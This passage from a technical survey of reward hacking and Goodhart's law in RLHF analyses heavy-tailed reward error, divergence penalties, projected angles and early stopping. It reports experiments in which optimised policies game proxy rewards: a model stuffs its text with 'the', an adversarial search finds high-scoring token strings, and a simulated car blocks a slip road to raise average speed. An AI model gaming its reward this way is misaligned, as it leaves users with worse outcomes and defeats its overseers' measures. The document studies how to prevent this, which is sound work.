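Coverage can describe such an error if we give it a size. Let b be the root-mean-square difference, under the reference policy, between what the labellers reward and what the designer wants, and let εₙ be the estimation error after n comparisons. The average error under a policy π is then at most

√C(π) · (εₙ + b)

More data reduces only εₙ, so if b is 0.1 and C(π) is 4, the bound never falls below 0.2. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* allows for errors like b, since it makes no assumption about the source of the reward model's error.

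Data can also fall short when no single reward explains people's choices, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For this setting, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest competitor, and they prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible. For any number of comparisons and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm falls short by at least 1/8, even though the reference policy gives every response at least half as often as an ideal policy would.

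## Does a KL penalty protect against heavy-tailed reward error?

In the previous section's one-in-a-million example, a small KL divergence allowed a large average error, even though the reward model was never wrong by more than 1. If a few errors are far larger than that, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They define catastrophic Goodhart as strong optimisation of the proxy leaving the true reward no higher than it was under the reference policy, where training started. The true reward need not fall below that level.

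The work began with two forum posts by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa in May 2023, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and, six days later, a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. Let V be the true reward of a response, X the reward model's error and U = V + X the proxy reward. By the regressional identity, selecting on the proxy always helps when the error is independent and normal, and Thomas and Kwa wanted to know which other kinds of error are equally harmless. The posts model optimisation as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The 2024 paper adds the KL-penalised training used in RLHF.

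### How to buy reward with rare responses

A reward R is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

e^(sx) · P(R > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

so that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A Pareto distribution with index 3, for which P(R > x) = 1/x³ when x is at least 1, is heavy-tailed. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five, whereas 51% of the Pareto draws above 4 are also above 5.

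If response length is capped, there are finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking no reward model has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

By their Theorem 1, if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any chosen reward level and any positive KL level, some distribution has a higher average reward and a lower KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof moves a little probability onto responses whose reward is above a high threshold. The table shows the results of this change for two thresholds, using the Pareto reward, whose mean is 1.5.

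| Threshold | Reference probability above it | New probability above it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

Responses above 1,000 have an average reward of 1,500, so giving them a probability of 0.01 adds about 15 to the expected reward. The KL divergence is 0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99, or 0.15 nats. With the higher threshold, the same gain requires about 500 times less KL divergence, but the coverage coefficient is a thousand times larger.

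In general, the proof gives a probability of c/t to responses above t, which raises the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is then roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(R > t) )

For a heavy tail, log(1/P(R > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average of R by a fixed amount in this way shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, P(R > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t. Raising the average by 10 in this way then takes about 10 nats at every high threshold, and the minimum for any method is 7.6 nats.

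Theorem 3 extends the result from reward distributions to language models. If a policy raises the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, its KL divergence from the reference policy equals the KL divergence between the two policies' reward distributions.

If the true reward is light-tailed, it barely changes under such a policy. For a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' bound limits the gain in true reward to √(2 · KL). The policy in the second row of the table gains 15 points of proxy reward but at most 0.024 points of true reward.

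### Would training find such a policy?

These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but training may find a different one. The formula for the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective divides by Z, the average of e^(U/β) under the reference policy. For a heavy-tailed proxy reward, Z is infinite at every β, so there is no optimal policy and the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit than the divergence is to shrink to zero. If both grow, the true reward might still improve.

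They are more pessimistic about training runs that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In the Pareto example, raising the target from 0.15 to 0.25 nats while keeping the probability above the threshold at 0.01 allows a threshold 28 times higher, which increases the gain in reward from 15 to about 420. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, using 0.1 nats to improve it raises it by at most 0.45 points. An optimiser that maximises the sum of true reward and error will therefore use nearly all of the allowed divergence to increase the error.

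In one test, researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization and a KL target of 0.5. A reward model served as the true reward, and they added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers note that clipping large rewards, which some implementations do, would have prevented this.

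### Independent errors

Theorem 4 is meant to cover the favourable case, in which the true reward of the KL-optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. It assumes that V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U is continuous. The statement omits a condition given in the surrounding text, that X and V are independent, and the theorem is false without it. For example, if V is normal and X = −2V, then U = −V, and optimising the proxy drives the true reward down without limit.

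When V and X are independent, the result follows from the exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each combination of V and X by e^((V+X)/β), which splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). The true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised it directly with the same β, although the error adds to the KL divergence. For example, if V and X are normal with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.25, β = 0.5 gives an average true reward of 2 and an average error of 0.5.

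Even then, the tails must be somewhat lighter than the theorem states. An error with an exponential tail e^(−x) is light-tailed by the definition above, but Z is infinite when β ≤ 1, so the optimal policy in the theorem does not exist.

Theorems 5 and 6, which come from the forum posts, replace the KL penalty with selection above a threshold t and also assume that the error and the true reward are independent. Under Theorem 5, the average true reward returns to its unselected value as t increases, provided that the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the true reward's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Under Theorem 6, the average true reward grows without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential. Theorem 6 generalises a consequence of Gao and colleagues' regressional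 identity.

Suppose, for example, that the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages zero before selection. The table shows the average true reward among responses with a proxy reward of at least t, for three kinds of independent error.

| Threshold t | Standard normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
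| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

A good response passes the threshold if its error is at least t − 1, and a bad one if its error is at least t + 1. With normal error, errors of at least t + 1 become rarer relative to errors of at least t − 1 as t rises, so nearly every response that passes is good. With Pareto error, the odds in favour of a good response are ((t + 1)/(t − 1))³, which approach one to one as t rises. The selected responses then have such large errors that a difference of 2 in true reward hardly affects which responses pass. With exponential error, the odds stay at e² for every threshold, so this case fits neither theorem.

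Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In most runs, the true reward varied twice as much as the error. With normal error, the true reward rose steadily as n increased. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the fall began at an n of about 100 to 1,000. With Lévy-distributed error, which has no finite mean, selection produced almost no gain in true reward.

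### When the correlation turns negative

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach similar results by examining the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among the top fraction of proxy values. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. In the example above, exponential error gives the weak form because good and bad responses that pass the threshold have the same average proxy reward, so selecting harder favours neither. Pareto error gives the strong form. At t = 10, the good responses that pass have an average proxy reward of 14.5 and the bad ones 15.5, so selecting harder favours the bad ones.

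When the true reward is bounded and the error follows a power law, a rough rule is to keep at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) fraction of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, one should discard only about half of the options, and keeping just the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold for all distributions. In one example where both the error and the true reward follow power laws, the true reward begins to decline only when selection is stricter than about one in four million.

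They could not analyse a uniform true reward with lognormal error, although their computations suggested that the true reward rises, falls and rises again. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues implies that the true reward eventually returns to its average without selection, because lognormal error is subexponential and a uniform reward is bounded.

### Light-tailed rewards that still overoptimise

To see which case applied to existing systems, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The distributions of Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

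They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed for finding jailbreaks. The highest-scoring sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged 0.33. The sequence's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

These measurements, from 2024, provide little evidence about the far tail. The low-KL policies in the Pareto example rely on responses with a reference probability of one in a billion or less, which a sample of 30,000 will almost certainly miss. The search reached further into the tail but covered only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel,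 though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Light-tailed errors cannot explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed with learned reward models if those errors are also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, for instance because responses with large errors have features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy-tailed errors, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them. Leo Gao, the first author of the scaling laws paper, commented under the 2023 post that he found dependence a much more likely cause than independent heavy-tailed noise.

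If the error depends on the true reward, selection can stop increasing the true reward even when the error is zero on average for every value of the true reward. A footnote in the 2024 paper gives an example in which the true reward V is standard normal and the reward model is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The average true reward under selection approaches 1, not 0 as the footnote states, because very high proxy values come almost entirely from the noisy interval, and within it a higher V makes the threshold easier to reach. With either limit the true reward stops growing, so the example shows that Theorem 6 needs more than unbiased, light-tailed errors.

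Moving the noisy interval produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose the error is noisy only where V lies between −2 and −1, so that the reward model misjudges poor responses. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is still 0.80. The average true reward is 1.26 among responses with a proxy reward of at least 1, and 1.57 at a threshold of 2. It then falls to 0.53 at a threshold of 3 and −0.97 at 4, and approaches −1 as the threshold rises further. Independent errors can't cause this, because selecting on the proxy then never makes the average worse than random choice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise.

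### Formal laws without independence

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case with dependent errors in which the average true reward falls without limit, although the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward. The error's tail gets slightly heavier as responses get worse, so the most extreme proxy values come from the worst responses.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do not assume independence, and they redefine the categories. They examine how the correlation and the average true reward change as the threshold rises.

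| Category | Correlation above the threshold | Average true reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Independent power laws, with a heavier tail for the true reward |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum | Normal true reward and normal error |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded true reward and independent Pareto error |
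| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum | Large errors mainly on bad responses |

The names here differ from the earlier ones. When an independent heavy-tailed error cancels all the improvement, Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic", *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls it "strong", and Majka and El-Mhamdi classify it as "weak" in their table.

Majka and El-Mhamdi don't prove a general theorem for dependent errors but work out two cases. In one, the true reward and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true reward among responses with a proxy reward above m is then approximately

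m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is greater than b, which makes the coefficient positive, and conclude that the case is benign for any covariance. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the coefficient is positive whenever a + c is positive, which means that the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, but that proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward before any selection. A jointly normal model therefore can't explain a true reward that first rises and then falls.

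In the other case, the true reward G is exponential with mean 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−G · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x ≥ η

Bad responses, with G close to zero, are thus far more likely to have huge errors. Across all responses, the error follows a power law, and the average G among those with an error above x is exactly (η/x)^(b−1). The case is strong, because the average G approaches its minimum of zero as x grows. It also reverses the usual effect of the tail, since a larger b makes the error's tail lighter but makes the average G decline faster. With η = 1 and x = 10, the average G is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. Because b also controls how closely large errors are tied to bad responses, the thickness of the tail alone isn't enough to predict the damage.

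### Penalties that survive heavy tails

The coverage coefficients in the Pareto table suggest a remedy. The previous section's Cauchy–Schwarz argument also applies to the proxy reward. Let w = π/π_ref, and let m_ref and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Then

E_π[U] − E_ref[U] = E_ref[(w − 1)(U − m_ref)] ≤ σ · √(C(π) − 1)

A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore limits the gain in proxy reward whenever the variance is finite, with no other assumption about the tail. The Pareto reward has a variance of 0.75, so any policy that gains 15 points must have a coverage coefficient of at least 301, however high the threshold.

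The protection disappears when the reward has infinite variance. For example, a Pareto reward with index 1.5 has a finite mean but infinite variance. A policy that gives a total probability of 0.000005 to responses with rewards above 1,000,000 adds 15 to the average reward, with a coverage coefficient of only about 1.025.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of penalties that includes both KL and chi-squared divergence. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

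D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_ref[w^α]

The Rényi divergence of order α equals log C(π) at α = 2 and becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, uses the divergence of order α to bound the gain if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Order 2 therefore requires a finite variance. Order 4 requires only a finite moment of order 4/3, which the Pareto reward with index 1.5 has. KL divergence does worst because orders close to 1 require very high moments to be finite.

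Zhang and colleagues assume the same moment when they derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is so loose that the policy can always give a top-scoring response, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold τ:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · max(r(x, y) − τ, 0)^(1/(α−1))

Under a KL penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward. With a penalty of order 2, the weight grows only linearly above a threshold, as in the pessimistic version of best-of-N.

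Their main guarantee for RLHF covers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some constants K and θ. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but not power laws like Pareto. For these rewards, the gain in proxy reward is at most of order (D_α + constant)^(1/θ). When α = 2, this bound grows as a power of log C(π), so it is much tighter than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound at large divergences.

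The guarantee limits only the proxy reward. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1 and −1 and independent Pareto error, the best policy under a chi-squared limit has an average true reward of 0.20 when τ = 10 and 0.02 when τ = 100. Loosening the limit raises τ, so a limit that is too loose still cancels the improvement in true reward. Their remark that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart is also based on the proxy reward, which they show grows only like (log n)^(1/θ). In Kwa and colleagues' simulations, the true reward fell anyway.

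Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small proxy reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to a power κ and keeping its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not affect best-of-n. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty and κ of 6 or more, but it generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

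In the next experiment, the heavy tail arose during training. A policy sent token IDs directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, an attack known to find nonsensical sequences with very high scores. Under the KL penalty, the reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and an independent reward model's score eventually fell. Under penalties of order 2 and 4, both models' scores rose, and the independent model's score levelled off.

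Both experiments used β = 1 for every order. The Rényi divergence of a policy never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders penalised the same policy at least as heavily. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger penalty, and separating it from the effect of the order itself would require a comparison with a well-tuned KL penalty.

### What this line of work borrowed

The 2023 posts were closer to the formal accounts of Goodhart's law than the later paper based on them was. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* addresses the regressional case in Garrabrant's taxonomy and lists Skalse and colleagues' theorem as related work. One of its authors told a reader that Skalse and colleagues, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, had already formalised how optimising for one goal can harm another. This author thought it more interesting to show that optimisation can fail even when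 the error is independent of the true reward.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about limited resources, but not Skalse and colleagues or the taxonomy. It draws most clearly on the regressional identity, by way of Gao and colleagues.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite Manheim and Garrabrant on the possible causes of Goodhart's law, but do not cite Skalse and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite all three papers. They credit Skalse and colleagues with a formalisation of reward hacking in reinforcement learning and say that Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy separates cases without fully formalising the problem, but their proofs use neither the formalisation nor the taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues build on Kwa and colleagues and on Huang and colleagues' chi-squared work, and cite none of the three papers.

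Hackability would not have helped with any of these theorems, because it does not distinguish normal error from Pareto error.

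## What did the authors of the definition turn to next?

Theorem 1 implies that practically every learned reward is hackable, so the 2022 definition cannot rank reward models from better to worse. Its first author, Joar Skalse, later co-wrote several papers that measure on a scale what the definition treats as yes or no. His 2022 co-author David Krueger joined him on one of them.

### An angle between two rewards

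Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, list the hackability theorem among earlier results and aim instead to quantify how much reward functions differ. They remove the part of each reward function that cannot affect its ranking of policies, rescale what remains to a standard size, and then measure the distance between the results. Subtracting one original reward function from the other would not work, because scaling up a reward function leaves its ranking of policies unchanged but can make the difference arbitrarily large.

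*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which Skalse also co-wrote, uses a distance of this kind called the projected angle. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, so it can be pictured as an arrow. Projecting the arrow onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ removes the part that has no effect on the ranking. The projected angle between two reward functions is the angle between their arrows after this projection.

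With a single prompt, the projection just subtracts the average reward over all responses. In the earlier three-response example, the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1 become −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is 0.866, so the angle is 30°. For the more accurate proxy, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.001, the angle is only about 0.017°. Both proxies are hackable, but the smaller angle shows that the second is far closer to the true reward.

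Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which the 2022 paper calls equivalence. So when every policy is available and neither reward is trivial, a pair is hackable exactly when its angle is above zero.

Distances of this kind also limit the damage. Suppose a change from policy π to policy π′ does not lower the proxy return. The *STARC* paper proves that the loss in true return J is at most

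J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

where d is the distance between the two rewards, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. The constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. There is a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so in a given environment the worst possible loss is small exactly when the distance is small. In the example, the proxy at 30° allows a change from C to B that costs half the range of the true return. The proxy at 0.017° allows a loss of at most about 0.025% of the range.

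In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one distance from this family had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret from optimising the wrong reward. EPIC, an earlier measure that does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, had a correlation of 0.78.

### How often does the true reward fall?

Karwowski and colleagues also needed a measure of the Goodhart effect itself. They rescale the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then optimise the proxy with steadily increasing pressure. The normalised drop height is

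highest true return at any pressure − true return at maximum pressure

The paper's formula has the two terms in the opposite order, but drops appear as positive values in its results. A height of zero means full optimisation of the proxy does at least as well as stopping at any earlier point.

One of their two optimisation methods adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and gradually reduces that bonus. With a single prompt, this is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF with a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. The other method makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value.

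They tested these methods in grid worlds, a grid with a cliff, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each run they drew a true reward and an unrelated random reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true return dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points.

That percentage depends on the blends, which range from proxies close to the true reward to nearly unrelated ones, so it does not estimate how often reward hacking occurs in practice. It also counts drops of any size. In follow-up experiments, the average drop height was about 0.03 or less, counting cases without a drop as zero. Drops tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, with a correlation of 0.29. The number of states had no significant effect.

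### Where the path turns

These drops have a geometric explanation, which an example with three responses can show. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 3 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. The reward model correctly scores A as the worst response but puts B and C in the wrong order. The projected angle is about 38°.

The policies form a triangle, and training starts in the middle, where every response is equally likely. In an environment with many steps, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, moving in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest.

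Inside the triangle, that direction is parallel to the projected proxy. Any angle below 90° guarantees that the true return rises too. A loses probability to B and C until it has none left, and C gains four times as fast as B. The policy then lies on the side between B and C, giving B 40% of the time and C 60%. The true return has risen from 1.67 to 2.4.

A's probability cannot go below zero, so the path must turn. The steepest direction still allowed moves probability from B to C. This raises the proxy return from 2.6 to 3, but the true return starts to fall, from 2.4 to 2, although neither reward function has changed.

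Some turns are harmless. If the true rewards were 0, 1 and 3, the true return would rise from 2.2 to 3 after the turn on the same path. In larger environments the path may turn many times, and the true return may start to fall at any of these turns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later stretches therefore run at a wider angle to the proxy, so a smaller difference between the two rewards is enough to make the true return fall.

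KL-penalised policies follow a smoother curve through the same triangle. With equal reference probabilities, as β decreases towards zero, the true return rises to about 2.19 near β = 0.95, then falls towards 2. The drop height is 0.06, compared with 0.13 along the path of steepest ascent. The geometry explains why a curve can rise and then fall, but it does not imply either of the laws that Gao and colleagues fitted to their data.

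### Stopping in time, and what it costs

The same picture shows when to stop. Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and the next step makes an angle φ with the projected proxy. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of the step. A step lowers the true return only if this angle exceeds 90°, so harm is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. Written in terms of returns, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

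(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the projected proxy)

where distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between occupancy measures. The argument needs θ to be at most 90°, although the theorem allows angles up to 180°. The paper's pseudocode also reverses the inequality.

In the example, the projected proxy has length 2.16 and sin 38° is about 0.62, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy return rises by 2.16 per unit of distance on the first stretch but by only 0.71 on the second. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops training at the turn, where the true return peaks at 2.4.

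Given a correct upper limit on the angle, the rule guarantees that the true return never falls during training. When the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the rule also picks, from the policies on the path, the one with the best worst-case true return over all rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. If the limit is too low, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

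Stopping early loses reward that further training would have gained. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, which are also within 38° of the proxy, the rule stops training at 2.2, missing the remaining 0.8. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but the average loss from stopping early ranged from 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff grid. The median loss in the random environments was only 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss there.

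Karwowski and colleagues suggest recovering some of this loss by pausing at the stopping point, collecting more information about the true reward, and continuing with a better proxy. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the limit on the angle shrinks to zero as information accumulates. It resembles iterated RLHF, with a rule for when to collect the next comparisons.

The rule would be difficult to apply to a language model. Developers would need a limit on the angle, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from a costly source such as expert judgement. The angle also gives equal weight to every possible response to a prompt, and almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so it would mostly reflect how the reward model scores gibberish.

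The paper cites the 2022 definition only as related work. It calls the rise and fall one kind of reward gaming, and hackable pairs appear in none of its theorems. Its summary of the earlier result, that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, leaves out equivalent rewards, the pairs with an angle of zero.

### A low test error and a bad policy

Even a tiny angle can be dangerous when there are many responses. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, half worth 1 and half worth 0. A reward model scores them all correctly except for one worthless response, which it scores 2. The angle between the two rewards is about 0.23°, but the policy with the highest proxy return always gives the worthless response. The *STARC* bound still holds because U is large in this environment. With θ set to 0.23°, the stopping rule would end training while the probability of the worthless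 response was still about four in a million.

Test error gives less warning, because the reward model's average error is 0.000002 if the test responses are a uniform sample of the million. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues, who include Skalse and Krueger, call this an error-regret mismatch, meaning that the reward model has a low error on the data distribution but optimising it produces a policy with high regret. They measure regret against the best possible policy, on a scale where the worst policy has a regret of 1.

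They first show that if the data distribution gives every response some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. Let p be the probability of the rarest response and ε the average absolute error, with true rewards between 0 and 1. No single error can exceed ε/p, so the policy that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε/p. For this bound to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with a million equally likely responses, the average error must be at most 0.00000005.

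For their second result, they reversed the order, fixing the error first and then determining which data distributions are safe. Suppose the responses of some bad policy have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can give all of them the maximum score and still have an average error below ε, and the bad policy is then optimal under that reward model. If a prompt has more than 1/ε bad responses, every data distribution gives at least one of them a probability below ε. For an error of 0.01, more than 100 bad responses rule out every data distribution, and a language model can usually give far more than that.

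Penalties like the one in RLHF do not remove the problem. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response once in a million times, and all other responses are worth 1. If the reward model scores the worthless response at 2.6 and the rest correctly, its average error is 0.0000026. With β = 0.1, the optimal KL-penalised policy gives the worthless response 90% of the time. If the reference probability falls to one in a billion, a score of 3.3 has the same effect, and the average error drops to about three billionths. The required score grows only logarithmically as the response becomes rarer, so the average error can be as small as we like.

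When the reference policy and β are fixed, a low enough error still helps. As the error approaches zero, the trained policy approaches the one that the same penalty would produce with the true reward. In RLHF, a given accuracy on typical responses is therefore not enough to show that a policy is good unless something else, such as a coverage guarantee, limits how far the policy can raise the probability of rare responses.

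These worst-case results share a weakness with the hackability theorem. They show that some reward model with a low error leads to a bad policy, but not that a developer is likely to train such a model.

The definition of error-regret mismatch does not mention hackable pairs, but the two are related. A reward model whose optimal policy has positive regret cannot be equivalent to the true reward, so the pair is hackable unless the reward model is constant. But a hackable pair does not always lead to regret. The proxy with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.001 is hackable, yet the policy that maximises it always gives C and has no regret. A regret bound limits how large the loss can be, which neither hackability nor an angle above zero does.

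### What RLHF theorists took from this work

Theorists of RLHF have cited the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, but mostly as evidence that Goodhart effects occur. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite it once as such, in a list of studies related to Gao and colleagues' curve. They address a similar problem with different tools. Karwowski and colleagues protect against every true reward within an angle θ of the proxy, while Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret over all reward vectors within a distance δ of it.

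With proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3, δ = 2, and distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, their best policy gives B 25% of the time and C 75%. It sometimes gives B in case B's proxy reward is too low, but it never gives A. In an experiment with a held-out gold reward model, a version of their method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the standard algorithm it modifies. A method that protected against the worst-case reward instead of the worst-case regret reached only 0.79.

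*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Karwowski and colleagues' paper, but Majka and El-Mhamdi leave that paper out of their review of attempts to formalise Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin study rewards from automated checks and build on the original 2022 definition.

The work on error-regret mismatch overlaps most with learning theory. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) use the Cauchy–Schwarz bound familiar from work on coverage, and split the coverage coefficient into separate parts for changes in prompts and changes in responses. Like the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, their bound allows a large regret even when the training error is low. In their review of related work, they mention neither Fluri and colleagues nor Karwowski and colleagues. They cite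 Zhu and colleagues and other work on coverage for theory, and cite experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues, to show that reward models are unreliable.

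## Can hacking be defined so that ordinary reward models fit?

The projected angle compares two rewards across every available response, including gibberish that no model would write. Laidlaw and colleagues compare them only on the reference policy's behaviour. In their view, designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal within some familiar range of behaviour, and hacking happens when optimisation pushes the policy outside that range. They explicitly contrast their definition with the 2022 one.

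### Two requirements

A definition of hacking must first exclude absurd proxies. If a developer optimised the negative of the true reward, the true reward would fall, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy.

Second, a definition needs a threshold of failure, a level of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacking. A language model that ends up writing nonsense has clearly hacked its reward, but one that ends up writing mediocre answers arguably has not, even if better answers were possible.

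They say that the 2022 definition is meant to meet only the first requirement, and that it is "clearly too restrictive" because an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues imply that this claim about scaling is nearly correct for RLHF, where policies can randomise, but wrong for finite sets of policies such as the cleaning robot's eight plans.

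Laidlaw and colleagues also reject an approach from robust reinforcement learning that limits the difference between the proxy and the true reward to a fixed amount in every state. They find that in many realistic cases of hacking, the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states.

### A correlation and a baseline

Their definition starts by putting both rewards on a common scale. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, and let σ_R and σ_R̃ be their standard deviations over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The standardised rewards are

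Z = (R − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R and Z̃ = (R̃ − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃

R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if the average of Z̃ · Z under the reference policy's occupancy measure equals r, and r is positive. This average is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy does worse than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

The proxy itself is hackable if this is true of some policy with the highest possible proxy return.

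One of their examples is a simulated motorway junction where a few self-driving cars merge among human drivers. The true reward is high when the average commute is short, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving. After optimisation for the proxy, a self-driving car stops permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrive.

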